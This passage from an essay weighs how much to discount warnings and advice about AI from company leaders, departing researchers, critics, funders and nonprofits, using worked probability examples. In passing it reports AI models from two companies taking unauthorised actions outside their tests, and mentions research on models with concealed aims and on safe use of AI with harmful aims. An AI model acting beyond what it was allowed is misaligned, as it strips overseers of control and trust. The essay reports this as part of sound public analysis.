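Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies answering to an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

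Amodei believed in the danger eight years before Anthropic existed, so the company's shares can't have caused his opinion. This is strong evidence that he didn't invent the danger to sell Claude. Karpf, a critic, accepts that Amodei means what he says but won't say the same of Altman or Musk.

But Amodei's early opinions only support the credibility of his later ones on the same questions. In 2013 he had no view on which revenue threshold a testing law should use, or on whether Anthropic should lead the field. He formed those opinions after he had a stake in them. His position on regulation has also changed. In 2023 and 2024 he thought binding rules were premature because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and in 2025 Anthropic supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He asked for binding tests in June 2026, after it became clear from an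 Anthropic model how much damage AI could do to computer security. That is a good reason to change his mind, but he also did so when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and could meet strict standards more easily than most of them. The timing is consistent with either explanation.

A stake can also affect which sincere beliefs someone voices. Amodei presumably holds many opinions about AI that he has never put in an essay. If Anthropic's staff notice that some warnings bring good publicity and others bring angry calls from investors, the company could end up giving a slanted picture without anyone saying anything false.

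### Would a plot be foolish?

Alexander's third argument is that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". A company that wanted mild rules to hold back its rivals would take a large risk by telling legislators that its product might kill them, because they could respond with much harsher rules. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which would destroy most of the value of Anthropic's shares.

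The argument is strongest against the charge of hype, because a company can boast about its product's abilities without mentioning extinction, as most software companies do. It is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture, because companies in other industries have asked for regulation and benefited from it. *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, in TechRadar, quotes the American vice president complaining about this. Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed with Amodei, which also fits capture better than hype. If Anthropic were using its caution to stand out from its rivals, their agreement would make it stand out less, but all the large companies could want rules that protect them.

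The argument doesn't address motivated reasoning. A plot has to make sense to the people who plan it, but a bias doesn't, because nobody plans it. Amodei could have good reasons to believe in the danger and still be too easily convinced that the best response is one his company can accept.

### People who gave up money to leave

Coxon's resignation looks like the best answer to the charge that these warnings are marketing. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees' shares don't start to vest until they have stayed for six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said.

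That is true of Anthropic, but he still has shares in OpenAI, his former employer. If warnings hurt AI companies, he was speaking against his remaining financial interest. If the hype theory is right and warnings make AI companies look more valuable, he still gains from them. His shares therefore can't settle the question on their own. His timing counts for more, because anyone mainly interested in money would have waited another two months.

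Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, a refusal that Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. He risked the money to keep the right to speak, which suggests that he thought he had something important to say. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. His refusal is good evidence of what he believed in 2024, but his career and reputation have since come to depend on the warning.

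A sacrifice like this can show that someone is sincere, but sincerity is limited evidence that he is right. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a person warning about AI is just saying what suits him, and that sincere people are right 80 percent of the time. As in the earlier calculations, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the listener's estimate that it is correct from 50 to 60 percent. Now suppose the speaker also gives up $2 million, which 10 percent of sincere people would do but only 0.5 percent of insincere ones. The ratio rises to 3.4 and the estimate to 77 percent. Even if he gave up $2 billion, the estimate could reach at most 80 percent, because sincere people are still wrong one time in five.

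People who give up a fortune for their beliefs may tend to be too sure of themselves, since someone with doubts is less likely to make that sacrifice. People have given up far more than $2 million for religions that contradict one another.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. Stanciuc stresses that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate. So his resignation is evidence that a well-placed researcher was frightened, but it provides little evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic, and he didn't claim otherwise.

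A company of Anthropic's size would also probably produce a few such resignations even if the fear were mistaken, and someone who left because he thought the danger was exaggerated would get much less attention. The opinions of employees who stay are more informative. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed slower development. Many of them presumably hold shares that could lose value in a slowdown, though they would lose less if it applied equally to every company.

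### Three claims in one warning

Amodei's message combines several claims, and Anthropic's interest in them differs.

Of Anthropic's claims, the claim that AI is dangerous has the most support from people with no link to the company. Anthropic's interest in making it is mixed, because a frightening product attracts both investors and regulators. Its statement that its models are extremely capable deserves some discount, but its statement that it doesn't know how to control future models deserves almost none.

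The claim that governments should regulate frontier AI is harder to judge as a whole, because Anthropic would gain from some versions of regulation and lose from others. Mandatory testing would cost Anthropic more money than having no rules, but it would cost some rivals even more, and it would restrict Anthropic less than the pause that Sanders wants. When Amodei supports a rule, a listener can ask which alternative he is rejecting. His proposals deserve the least discount when they bind Anthropic and exempt weaker companies, and the most when they leave enforcement to the companies themselves.

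The claim that a careful company must stay at the front of AI development serves Anthropic's interests. It implies that Anthropic should raise more money, hire more people and build stronger models, which it would want to do even if AI posed no danger. The evidence for the claim is also hard to check, since outsiders can't see how careful the company is or what its rivals would do without it.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) makes the best case for this claim from outside the companies. Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, his Plan C has the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can and then stop. They would use their lead for safety research with very advanced AI, and release a superintelligence only when a more reckless company is about to catch up. He calls the plan dangerous but can't think of a better one without a pause.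 SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the policy he opposes and one that Coxon more or less followed.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has admired Alexander since his teens but disagrees with him here. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin says that Plan C is effectively the same as the plans of people who openly want America to dominate. Each group believes that AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", and concludes that it should build AI faster.

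Buterin's objection identifies the step that a listener should discount most. Nothing in the danger itself implies that Anthropic should be the one to build AI, and a listener who accepted only the danger might want to close the company. Anthropic benefits once the listener also believes that it is more careful than its rivals and would stop in time. There is some evidence against the second belief. Plan C requires the leaders to give up their lead without waiting for everyone else, whereas Anthropic's prospectus, as one close reader understood it, commits the company to slow down only if the whole industry does. (Whether an individual researcher should join such a company is a different question, because she could do some good there even if the plan is a bad one.)

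### Money against regulation

The people who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture also have a stake, mostly in lighter regulation, because investors in young AI companies lose money if testing becomes expensive. Amodei can be accused of self-interest whether he calls AI safe or dangerous, but Sacks and Baker hold the views one would expect of people in their position.

Alexander's defence of Amodei also helps some of them. Amodei himself says that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down and leading to capture. Many held that view long before they invested in AI, so it is probably sincere and deserves the same treatment as Amodei's. An investor's early libertarianism can explain why he distrusts regulators in general, but it doesn't show that he has judged this testing law fairly.

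The two sides differ in what their members have given up. Coxon and Kokotajlo risked money to call for caution. The equivalent on the other side would be someone who left a well-paid job at a safety organisation because he thought the danger was exaggerated, or an investor in open-weights models who supported strict tests for them. The investor's support would be especially good evidence, because he would be speaking against his own interest about rules he understands.

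Some claims on this side are so weak that they hardly need a discount. Baker said he had heard from people he trusts that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. A secondhand report from a critic and a denial from the company should barely change an outsider's view in either direction.

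Johnston tried to find out who was behind the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Coxon's resignation. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identify dozens of accounts, and sort their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling the movement a "doomer cult" or criticising the evaluators at METR. Posts of all nine kinds increased sharply after the resignation. He traces much of the activity to accounts linked to the White House, to the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. Trump also posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

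Johnston also has a stake. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and his conclusion discredits its opponents. His method favours that conclusion too. He searched for accounts that spread the attacks, so he can't say what share of all sceptics have ties to the industry. He didn't analyse the accounts that praised Coxon the same way, and they must have become busier that week too. One would expect a sudden rise in posting after a huge news story whether people were reacting independently or taking part in a campaign. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who think safety fears are hype.

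His account of who funds whom is more useful than his graphs, because anyone can check it. It shows that a legislator who hears the same argument from a podcast, a political group and a venture capital firm may be hearing from one set of investors.

### Money for regulation

Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public. One reason to discount their warnings is that their biggest funder has ties to Anthropic. Another is that a testing law would create work for testers. Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he would place inside companies, so METR would gain staff and influence from his plan even if it took no money from Anthropic. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, argues that METR is too small to be a real check on Anthropic and that the company could take away any authority METR has.

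The tests that favour Amodei on the danger of AI mostly favour these groups too. Many of their founders were worried when hardly anyone would pay them for it. The groups do worse on statements against interest, which for them would include announcing that the danger had fallen, that a rival's approach had made their own unnecessary, or that a law they had campaigned for had done no good. Readers can look for such statements before deciding how much to trust a group's next warning.

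Anthropic's promise to back its June proposal with money makes this more pressing. Some of that money may go to advocates who already agreed with the company, and accepting it won't make them less sincere. But a legislator who hears from both Anthropic and these advocates should ask who paid for the meeting, and count their support for the bill as one endorsement.

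## How should claims about which alignment work deserves money and staff be weighed?

A job at Anthropic could be the best use of one researcher's time even if the company's strategy is bad. Funders face a similar choice when they decide which research agenda to support. The people who know most about these choices have usually made them already, and want to believe they chose well.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

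The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document on how its AI, Claude, should behave. He explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought he might do more good there than anywhere else, though he wasn't confident, and he wanted to see up close the pressures he had written about from a distance.

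One objection specific to this job is that most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys any such document, in which case a better document won't help. Carlsmith gave this some weight, but thought an obedient AI could also do great harm if its instructions were badly chosen.

Other objections apply to anyone who cares about safety and joins an AI company. One is that the company may do more harm than good, for instance by speeding up the AI race. Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He didn't think his decision to join depended on this, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation. In a footnote he admitted that a new employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever the organisation already does, so anyone who makes this argument has to show why their own job is an exception.

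Some people think safety advocates should work only on restraining AI companies, and only from outside them. Carlsmith supports restraint but also wants research on making AI safe, since many proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for that research. He had little answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's researchers, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet". To protect his freedom to write, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for what he published about his work there.

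Much of the essay would be poor recruiting material for Anthropic. Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and said that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. One reader commented that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the objections differently.

He had already accepted the job when he published the essay, so its conclusion was fixed, like that of the clever arguer selling box B. But he included the objections, which a clever arguer would have left out. It would be more useful to know whether different facts would have led him to refuse the job, but no essay can show that. People who turn down such offers seldom publish their reasons, so readers mostly hear from those who accept.

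### Should he have taken the shares?

Carlsmith's pay included shares in Anthropic, and readers asked why he would accept them. One argued that someone whose work might show that an AI is too dangerous to release should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. The shares might bias his beliefs or tempt him to do what was best for a shareholder even when he knew it was worse for the world. But he didn't want to turn down so much money casually. He could give some away, and he also wanted to help his family, perhaps have children, and be free to leave and pay for his own projects. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

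An Anthropic employee who already had shares said in the discussion that they hardly ever thought about those shares when urging the company to do something expensive. The employee suspected that colleagues, status and a secure job were much stronger sources of bias. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take this account on trust.

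The employee may be right about colleagues, since debaters drifted far towards their own side without being paid to. Suppose that colleagues and status alone would give someone a 50 percent chance of endorsing the company whatever the truth, and that shares raise this to 60 percent. By the formula for b, refusing the shares would raise the likelihood ratio of an endorsement from 1.35 to 1.5. The gain is small, but as another commenter argued, a strong bias from friends does not justify adding a financial one.

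Refusing shares also lets others see that a speaker is independent. Inside the company, however, an employee's warning could be more persuasive if she owns shares, because she can say that she too will lose money if a product is delayed. Outsiders are less likely to be impressed, since many believe that talk of extinction raises the share price.

Several participants defended keeping their shares in order to donate them. According to one Anthropic employee, relatively early staff can pledge up to half of their shares to charity, and the company adds three times as much. If an employee with $10 million in shares pledged half, charities would receive $20 million, $15 million of it from Anthropic. If the match is also in shares, a 10 percent fall in their price would cost her $500,000 and the charities $2 million. An employee who cares about those charities may therefore worry more about the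 share price than one who cares only about her own money.

Carlsmith also considered what the general rule should be. If companies paid safety staff less than other researchers, people who care about money as well as safety might build stronger AI instead. A company could avoid this by paying the people who decide whether an AI is safe to release the same total, all in cash. They then wouldn't gain from a rise in the share price, which is the purpose of the rule.

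### The argument that such jobs do harm

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues against taking technical safety jobs at AI companies at all. Methods for inspecting and steering AI also help companies sell it, and research into a dangerous ability can give colleagues ideas for building it. Competitive pressure can lead managers to move researchers to work they never signed up for. Having safety researchers on staff also helps a company recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

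In comments below the essay, Ellen also complained that the careers charity 80,000 Hours lists jobs at AI companies. The charity replied that a job at one of them, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Its 2024 guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* points out that a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens there. Ellen answered that readers could click straight through to a vacancy without seeing the guide or its warnings, which anyone could check by visiting the website.

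Another commenter defended the jobs by arguing that somebody less worried about safety would otherwise take them. If someone else would have filled the post, a researcher does less harm by joining, but she also does less good, because her replacement would have done much of the same safety research. The argument works only if she is much better than her replacement at making AI safe and hardly any better at making it powerful.

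A critic who works at MIRI doubts that new employees could raise the alarm. Junior staff may never see the most sensitive information, and companies can withhold it from anyone who has spoken out. Events in September 2026 partly counter this doubt. Jacob Coxon reached a very large audience after four months at Anthropic, though he resigned to do it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly supported much of what Coxon said while still employed. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

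### Working through the claim

Suppose a safety researcher has offers from Anthropic and a government institute, and friends tell her she would do more good at Anthropic. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

She begins by separating what she can check from what she would have to take on trust:

| Premise | Can she check it? | b for an Anthropic employee |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can study AI models that outsiders can't | Yes | Not needed |
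| The company publishes useful safety research | Yes, by reading it | Not needed |
| Managers change plans because of safety findings | Partly | 0.5 |
| Rivals would behave worse without Anthropic's influence | Hardly | 0.7 |
| She would do less good at the institute | Partly, by asking both teams about the work | 0.6 |

The first two premises support the claim, but they matter less if the institute also gets early access to the models. She should ask the institute whether it does before she asks anyone's opinion. Suppose that after checking what she can, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance the claim is true.

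Next she lists each party's stake. Anthropic's staff have shares, friends there and a decision to justify. 80,000 Hours has recommended such jobs for years, and its staff would find it painful to conclude that they had sent people to do harm. Ellen had been pressing the charity to change its listings since at least May 2023. The critic at MIRI works for an organisation that wants development to stop.

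She might overlook one of the stakes that Zarkesh (2026) describes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the company made the world better. He argues that Anthropic's staff have a reason to think badly of their competitors, because they justify building powerful AI by saying that others would build it less responsibly. If OpenAI turned out to be trustworthy, they would have to wonder whether their own work had done harm. The premise about rivals therefore has the highest b in the table.

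The researcher can start from the earlier evidence to estimate b for the whole claim. Spending a few hours on one side gave values of up to 0.14, and drug trials sponsored by the maker implied 0.46. The value could easily be above 0.46 for an Anthropic employee's vague claim about the company, so the researcher tries 0.6 as well as a more trusting 0.3. She does the same for the critics.

Then she counts independent sources. She has heard from five supporters and three critics, but the supporters know one another and have read the same essays. Carlsmith names Evan Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher as examples of people who are right to work at Anthropic, so their agreement with him would be unsurprising. If errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the five supporters count as about 1.7 independent sources and the three critics as 1.5.

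Statements that go against the speaker's own interest are more useful to her than the endorsements. The critic at MIRI concedes that companies have done landmark safety work and a large share of interpretability research. Carlsmith is about to join Anthropic, yet he is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. She can accept both points with hardly any discount. This narrows the dispute to whether the research is worth the help it gives the company in the race.

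Zarkesh probably had shares when he left, so his doubts also ran against his financial interest. But he doubts that the company as a whole does good, not that a safety researcher can do good inside it, and he praises its safety research. A company with thousands of employees would also produce some public doubters whether or not the claim was true. The researcher therefore gives his letter a ratio of only 1.2 against the claim. She learns even less from Mrinank Sharma, who resigned in early 2026 after leading Anthropic's research on safeguards. In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore says Sharma's letter warns of a world "in peril" with hardly any specifics, so it is hard to tell which claim it counts against.

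According to Zarkesh, Anthropic has dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. But it has also delayed its next large training run and moved many researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer. In the earlier forecasting example, a delay prompted by the company's own safety team had a ratio of 3. But Nolan reports that OpenAI also took steps to pause training after AI models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions outside their tests. Anthropic's delay may have been caused more by embarrassment than by its safety team, so the researcher sets the ratio for the company's record at 1.5 in favour of the claim.

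Multiplying the ratios for the record, the letter and the eight opinions gives:

| b for supporters | b for critics | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 71% |

If she had ignored all eight opinions, she would have reached 56 percent. The opinions make a difference only if she thinks one side is more biased than the other, and she could easily get that wrong. She would probably learn more by spending an afternoon asking the institute which models it can test.

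### How sure does she need to be?

Whether 57 percent is enough depends on what she would gain if the claim were true and lose if it were false. The threshold for accepting is:

loss ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose joining Anthropic does one unit more good than joining the institute if the claim is true, and two units less if the claim is false and she stays for years. Then she should accept only if she is at least 67 percent confident that the claim is true. If she would discover her mistake within a year and leave, the loss might be only half a unit and the threshold 33 percent. At that threshold she should accept on every row of the table, so she doesn't need to settle who is more biased.

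Carlsmith's reasoning resembles the second case. He expected to learn a lot, and he hoped he would admit it and leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake. But the low threshold applies only to someone who would notice the mistake. Zarkesh had begun to doubt Anthropic while he worked there, and still "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left." If the researcher would notice and leave only one time in three, her expected loss is 1.5 units and her threshold is 60 percent, which only the last row of the table reaches.

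Naming a crux before she starts would help her notice. The critic at MIRI says the test that matters is whether a company can see that its efforts are failing and stop. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous essay (CA23, 2026), argues that the company is unlikely to have even a month's lead to use for safety research, but that it has probably improved its rivals' practices.

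She could write down that she will leave if, by the end of 2027, Anthropic releases a model because a rival is about to release one, despite its safety team's stated objections. The critic at MIRI would probably accept this as a fair test. Ellen might not, because safety research that helps a company sell its products would still do so if the company sometimes delayed their release.

### Claims about research agendas

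Researchers often recommend the kind of research they are trained to do and enjoy. Someone who likes training neural networks may conclude that experiments on neural networks are the best way to make AI safe, and a pause in AI development would take away her favourite work. A mathematician who wants more theory has the same problem, and both can be biased without having a financial stake.

Companies also have reasons to prefer some agendas. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

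| Agenda | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Small AI models made to misbehave on purpose, for study | 1% |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 0% |
| Safe use of AI that may have harmful aims | 0% |

The largest category in Delaney and colleagues' analysis of companies' safety research includes the method that made chatbots helpful enough to sell. This fits the idea that companies favour safety research that improves their products, but it could also mean that the method was promising. The analysis doesn't consider how promising each agenda is, so a funder can't conclude from a gap in the table that the neglected work deserves money. It also counts only published papers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies' reasons to study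 AI made to misbehave to grow little in future, yet Anthropic built a model with a concealed aim for its 2025 auditing exercise. Their later work was to recommend grants, and a finding that companies leave gaps makes such recommendations more useful.

A funder can apply the same steps to interpretability. Researchers can test whether a tool finds hidden aims better than a simpler method, but whether the tool will still work on AI much cleverer than its makers is a matter of judgement. Most of the people who make that judgement have spent years working on the tools. If ten of them from two closely connected laboratories agree, that may be little more evidence than the opinion of one or two.

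Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. In March 2025, the team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and gave them lower priority. This finding went against the team's own interest, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it.

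Suppose a funder had thought it 60 percent likely that these tools would beat simpler methods. A likelihood ratio of 4 against would lower that to 27 percent. The result is much weaker evidence about interpretability as a whole, because the simpler method also uses the network's internals. With a ratio of 1.3, the funder's confidence in interpretability would fall only from 60 to 54 percent. The team also had some interest in clearing the way for its next project, so the funder should still look at the experiments. But a laboratory that keeps recommending the same tools now has to explain why its own results would be different.

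Agendas that call for regulation or a pause deserve the same treatment. A governance researcher who says that technical work is hopeless is also arguing for her own field's funding. She would be more believable if she named a governance project that had failed or a technical result that had made her more hopeful.

### Grantmakers with ties to companies

Many of the people who first paid for AI safety work also have ties to Anthropic. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) reports that when the company began, well-known figures in the safety community told engineers to apply and allied billionaires invested. One early investor, Jaan Tallinn, is also a major donor to AI safety. Such an investment can give a donor both influence over a company and a reason to protect it.

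Grantmakers may also hope to work for a company that their decisions affect. Both Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 after years at Open Philanthropy. There is no sign that either favoured the company in order to be hired, but a grantmaker who hopes to do the same has the same kind of stake as an analyst who hopes to work for a bank she covers. Karnofsky stepped back from grants because of his marriage, but a grantmaker can hardly recuse herself from every decision that matters to a possible future employer.

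A funder's bias is easier to measure than a speaker's, because a funder leaves a record of decisions. Suppose a foundation with ties to Anthropic turns down 40 proposals in a year, ten of them from critics of the company. It could remove the applicants' names and send all 40, along with the proposals it accepted, to outside reviewers with no ties to any AI company. If the reviewers rate the critics' proposals higher than the foundation's staff did, and rate the others about the same, the foundation has probably been too hard on the critics. Ten proposals are too few to detect a small bias but might reveal a large one. It would also help to know whether the foundation has ever funded work that embarrassed Anthropic.

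The foundation might choose statisticians or computer security researchers who have never taken a public position on Anthropic as reviewers. It shouldn't simply choose people from the other side, because a campaigner for a pause also has a reason to score the critics' proposals generously.

### Nonprofits that depend on concern about AI

Anthropic may soon become a much larger source of charitable money than any of these funders. Pollard reports that it plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its stock market debut, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. That is about 140 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to risks from advanced AI, though the fund may spend much of its money on other causes. The co-founders' pledge adds $112 billion at the offer price. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*,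 points out that other shareholders bear part of the cost of the company's giving.

Every nonprofit that hopes for this money now has a stake in Anthropic's share price. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company is losing allies in the safety movement. Donors can watch how nonprofits behave over the next year. If a group criticised Anthropic until the company's staff could give away their shares and then fell silent, donors would have reason to discount its silence. They would also have reason to discount the criticism of a group that became much harsher after Anthropic refused it a grant.

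Nonprofits that warn about AI have a stake even if they never take a company's money, because their donors give out of concern. People argued about this after the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that openly works to speed up AI, published a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One reader suspected the founders of motivated reasoning because they could become extremely rich. Another replied that anyone could make the same charge against MIRI, because if its leaders announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would probably dry up and they could lose their jobs.

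MIRI's defenders replied that the founders of Mechanize could make far more money, and that MIRI's leaders could earn a good living elsewhere. Yudkowsky said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also pointed out that he had changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who had been paying for work on building AI as fast as possible, that alignment might be a serious problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical research would not be finished in time and that MIRI would mostly warn the public instead.

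These changes show he is willing to risk upsetting his donors. But both times he became more worried about AI, so they don't show what would happen if he became less worried. One defender thought donors would stay if he moved to a finer problem in alignment. That may be true, but telling them the danger is low would be a much bigger change. The gift protects his income, but not his reputation or his colleagues' jobs.

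A founder of Mechanize gave a similar defence. He had argued publicly against fears of AI since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company, and he could have made money without publishing his views. He also thought that people's social circles influence their opinions more than money does. This makes it unlikely that he invented his opinions to get rich. But another participant said that people will give up a lot to keep a flattering story about themselves, so an opinion can be biased even if it leaves the person who holds it worse off.

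Both organisations' opinions need a discount, but applying one doesn't mean accusing anyone of bad faith. The reader who compared the two disliked such accusations, because they are so easy to make against an opponent, and gave both sides the benefit of the doubt. Mechanize's founders have the larger financial stake, while Yudkowsky and Soares have made the larger public commitment. Given what the psychotherapy trials showed about such commitments, there is no good reason to set b much lower for MIRI just because it is a nonprofit. If b is the same for both, their opinions cancel out and only their arguments are left, which is a reason to spend the time on the critique of the book. That critique got much less discussion than the founders' motives.

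### The reader's own stake

Anyone deciding where to give or work also has a stake. A donor who has supported MIRI for ten years would like those gifts to have been wise. Someone with an offer from Anthropic would like to hear that taking it is right. A critic whose newsletter grows whenever she attacks the company would lose subscribers by praising it. They can't tell how biased they are by looking inward, so it is safer to discount their own opinions as they would anybody else's. If the researcher with two offers sets b at 0.5 for herself, her feeling that Anthropic is the better choice should move her from 50 to 60 percent, rather than to 80.

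Deciding on the criteria before learning who benefits helps most. A donor choosing between two research agendas could write down, before opening any proposal, that she will fund the team whose method beats a simple alternative on an agreed test, costs less per result, and has published at least one failure. She can then ask a friend to remove the names from the proposals. If she later learns that the winner is an organisation she dislikes and finds herself adding a fourth criterion, she has evidence of her own bias.

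A job-seeker can do some of this before starting the job. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. The researcher could go further and live on what the institute would have paid her. After Zarkesh left, he spent three months talking to people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. She could have similar conversations before she joins. People who turned down an offer from Anthropic rarely write essays about it, so she could find five of them and ask what they know that her friends there don't.

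Critics can make a similar commitment by saying in advance what would count in a company's favour. Someone who campaigns against Anthropic might announce that she would praise it for letting outside evaluators publish their findings without its approval. If the company then does so, her readers can see whether she keeps her word at the risk of losing subscribers.
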